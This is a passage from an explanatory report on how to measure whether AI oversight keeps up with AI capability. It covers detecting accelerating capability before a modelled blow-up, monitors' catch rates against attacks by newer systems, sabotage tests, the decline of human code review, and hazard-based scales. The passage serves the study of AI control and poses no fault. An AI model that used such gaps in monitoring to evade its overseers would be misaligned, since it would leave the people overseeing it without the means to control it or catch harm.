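improvements when $\ell$ is small. For an error rate of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. The power of two thirds comes from how the evidence accumulates. After $k$ improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by $k\ell$, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly in proportion to $(k\ell)^2$. Adding up the first $n$ gives about $\ell^2n^3/3$, so the number needed to reach a fixed amount of evidence grows as $\ell^{-2/3}$.

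The table gives exact results for $\varepsilon = 0.39$ and an initial growth rate that would double capability every 4.5 months. The last column is the average time left before the model's blow-up.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
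| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them to decide. By then, capability has grown 512-fold, improvements arrive about eleven times as fast as at the start, and usually between 0.85 and 2.8 months remain. If progress comes in many small steps, the observer can decide with most of the time still left.

These figures assume an observer with unusually good information, who knows the initial rate and the exact acceleration to test for, and sees every improvement when it occurs. They also assume that any acceleration starts with the first observation. An observer who tests again after each improvement would also have to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

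If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.59 times as many improvements, though they have not proved this. That would mean about 14 doublings and leave less than two weeks on average. If the size of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough for every case, because a small enough acceleration looks like none. However, real observers can use information the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and interviews with researchers.

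The theorem covers only acceleration in capability. Oversight can also fall behind when both sides improve steadily, and this takes time to detect too. Suppose an overseer's lead shrinks by 20 Elo points a quarter, and each quarterly estimate of the lead has a standard error of 50 points. On average, the estimated decline would first exceed twice its standard error at the seventh measurement. By then, the lead would have fallen by 120 points. If it began at 200, the overseer's chance of winning would have dropped from 76% to 61%.

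### Scales that could support a comparison

Much of the scale problem disappears if we ask only whether a single quantity rises or falls. Squaring a positive number or taking its logarithm can change how fast it seems to fall, but not whether it falls. Three of the proposed scales combine capability and oversight into one quantity, while returns exponents keep them separate.

The probability that oversight succeeds is the most direct of these. If last year's monitors caught 90% of attacks by last year's systems, and this year's monitors catch 85% of attacks by this year's systems, oversight has not kept up with capability on those attacks, however capability is measured. Measuring this requires repeated tests with the best available monitors, the newest systems and a comparable mix of tasks. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of their sabotage tests as low to moderate, because a company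 has to reproduce its own workflows in a safe environment.

The probability that oversight succeeds doesn't account for how often systems attempt something harmful or how much damage a miss would do. Small changes in this probability can also matter a great deal, since a fall from 99.9% to 99% means ten times as many misses.

Measuring demand and supply in human hours per adequately checked unit of work puts them on the same scale, as in Naito's workload model. To do this, a company would first have to define an adequate check, perhaps as one that catches 95% of planted serious flaws, and then measure how many hours it takes.

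The company would also have to choose the unit of work, which can change the trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* studied code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, from early 2024 to mid-2026. It excluded accounts that submitted changes in bulk from these two results:

- Where the study found no sign of AI use, the share of changes that another person reviewed stayed at about 80%.
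- Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for those changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

Regular contributors also submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%. If one contributor's output rose by that much while comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level, total comments on that person's work would rise by about 30%. Human review would then have stayed level per change, fallen per line and risen per contributor. None of these measures shows how many serious flaws the reviewers missed.

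*Comprehension Audits* proposes a unit that is harder to inflate, a contribution defined by its purpose and effect regardless of length. Even with a good unit, the hours scale leaves out work that people couldn't check adequately however long they spent. It also counts an hour spent on a website's colours the same as an hour spent on a model's training process, unless someone weights the hours by the consequences of failure.

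Hazard uses consequences as the scale, which is the third response that Bond and Lang suggested for test scores. Their paper *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* rescaled each score by the education that children with that score eventually completed. The gap appeared to grow rapidly until they corrected for measurement error, after which it was roughly constant. The equivalent for AI is Gan's comparison of how fast capability doubles the hazard with how fast safety research halves it.

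Education researchers can follow thousands of children into adulthood, but AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that a constant hazard was below about 30% a year. Near misses are more common, but a rising count could mean either that systems are more dangerous or that detection has improved. Researchers would also need a model of how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, and the estimated hazard would depend heavily on that model's assumptions. The hazard of catastrophe also leaves out smaller harms, and a gradual loss of control may have no clear date.

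Returns exponents describe how research progress responds to labour and to past progress. They don't depend on units, since counting oversight in thousands instead of ones changes neither $\lambda_S$ nor $\beta_S$. But they do depend on which quantity counts as oversight, which is why measuring it as $S^2$ instead of $S$ could reverse the race model's result. If $L$ is the labour for oversight research and $\dot S = S^{1-\beta_S}L^{\lambda_S}$, then

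$$\frac{d(S^2)}{dt} = 2\,(S^2)^{1-\beta_S/2}L^{\lambda_S}.$$

Using $S^2$ as the measure therefore halves $\beta_S$ and leaves $\lambda_S$ unchanged. The prediction of whether oversight reaches a ceiling does not change, because it depends only on $\lambda_S$ and the capability exponent.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) tries to remove this kind of ambiguity for capability by fixing one canonical scale and calculating exponents from it. Researchers using that scale would calculate the same exponent from the same data, but their agreement would not show that the scale tracks anything relevant to safety.

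Estimating the exponents would require a long record of research labour and results, measured on a scale that keeps the same meaning throughout. The estimates are uncertain even for capability. Li and colleagues cite a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which must be above 1 for progress to explode in their model. They cite no estimates of the corresponding exponents for oversight research. Exponents also don't include the starting level or the deadline, so even exact values would not show whether today's monitors are good enough for the next model.
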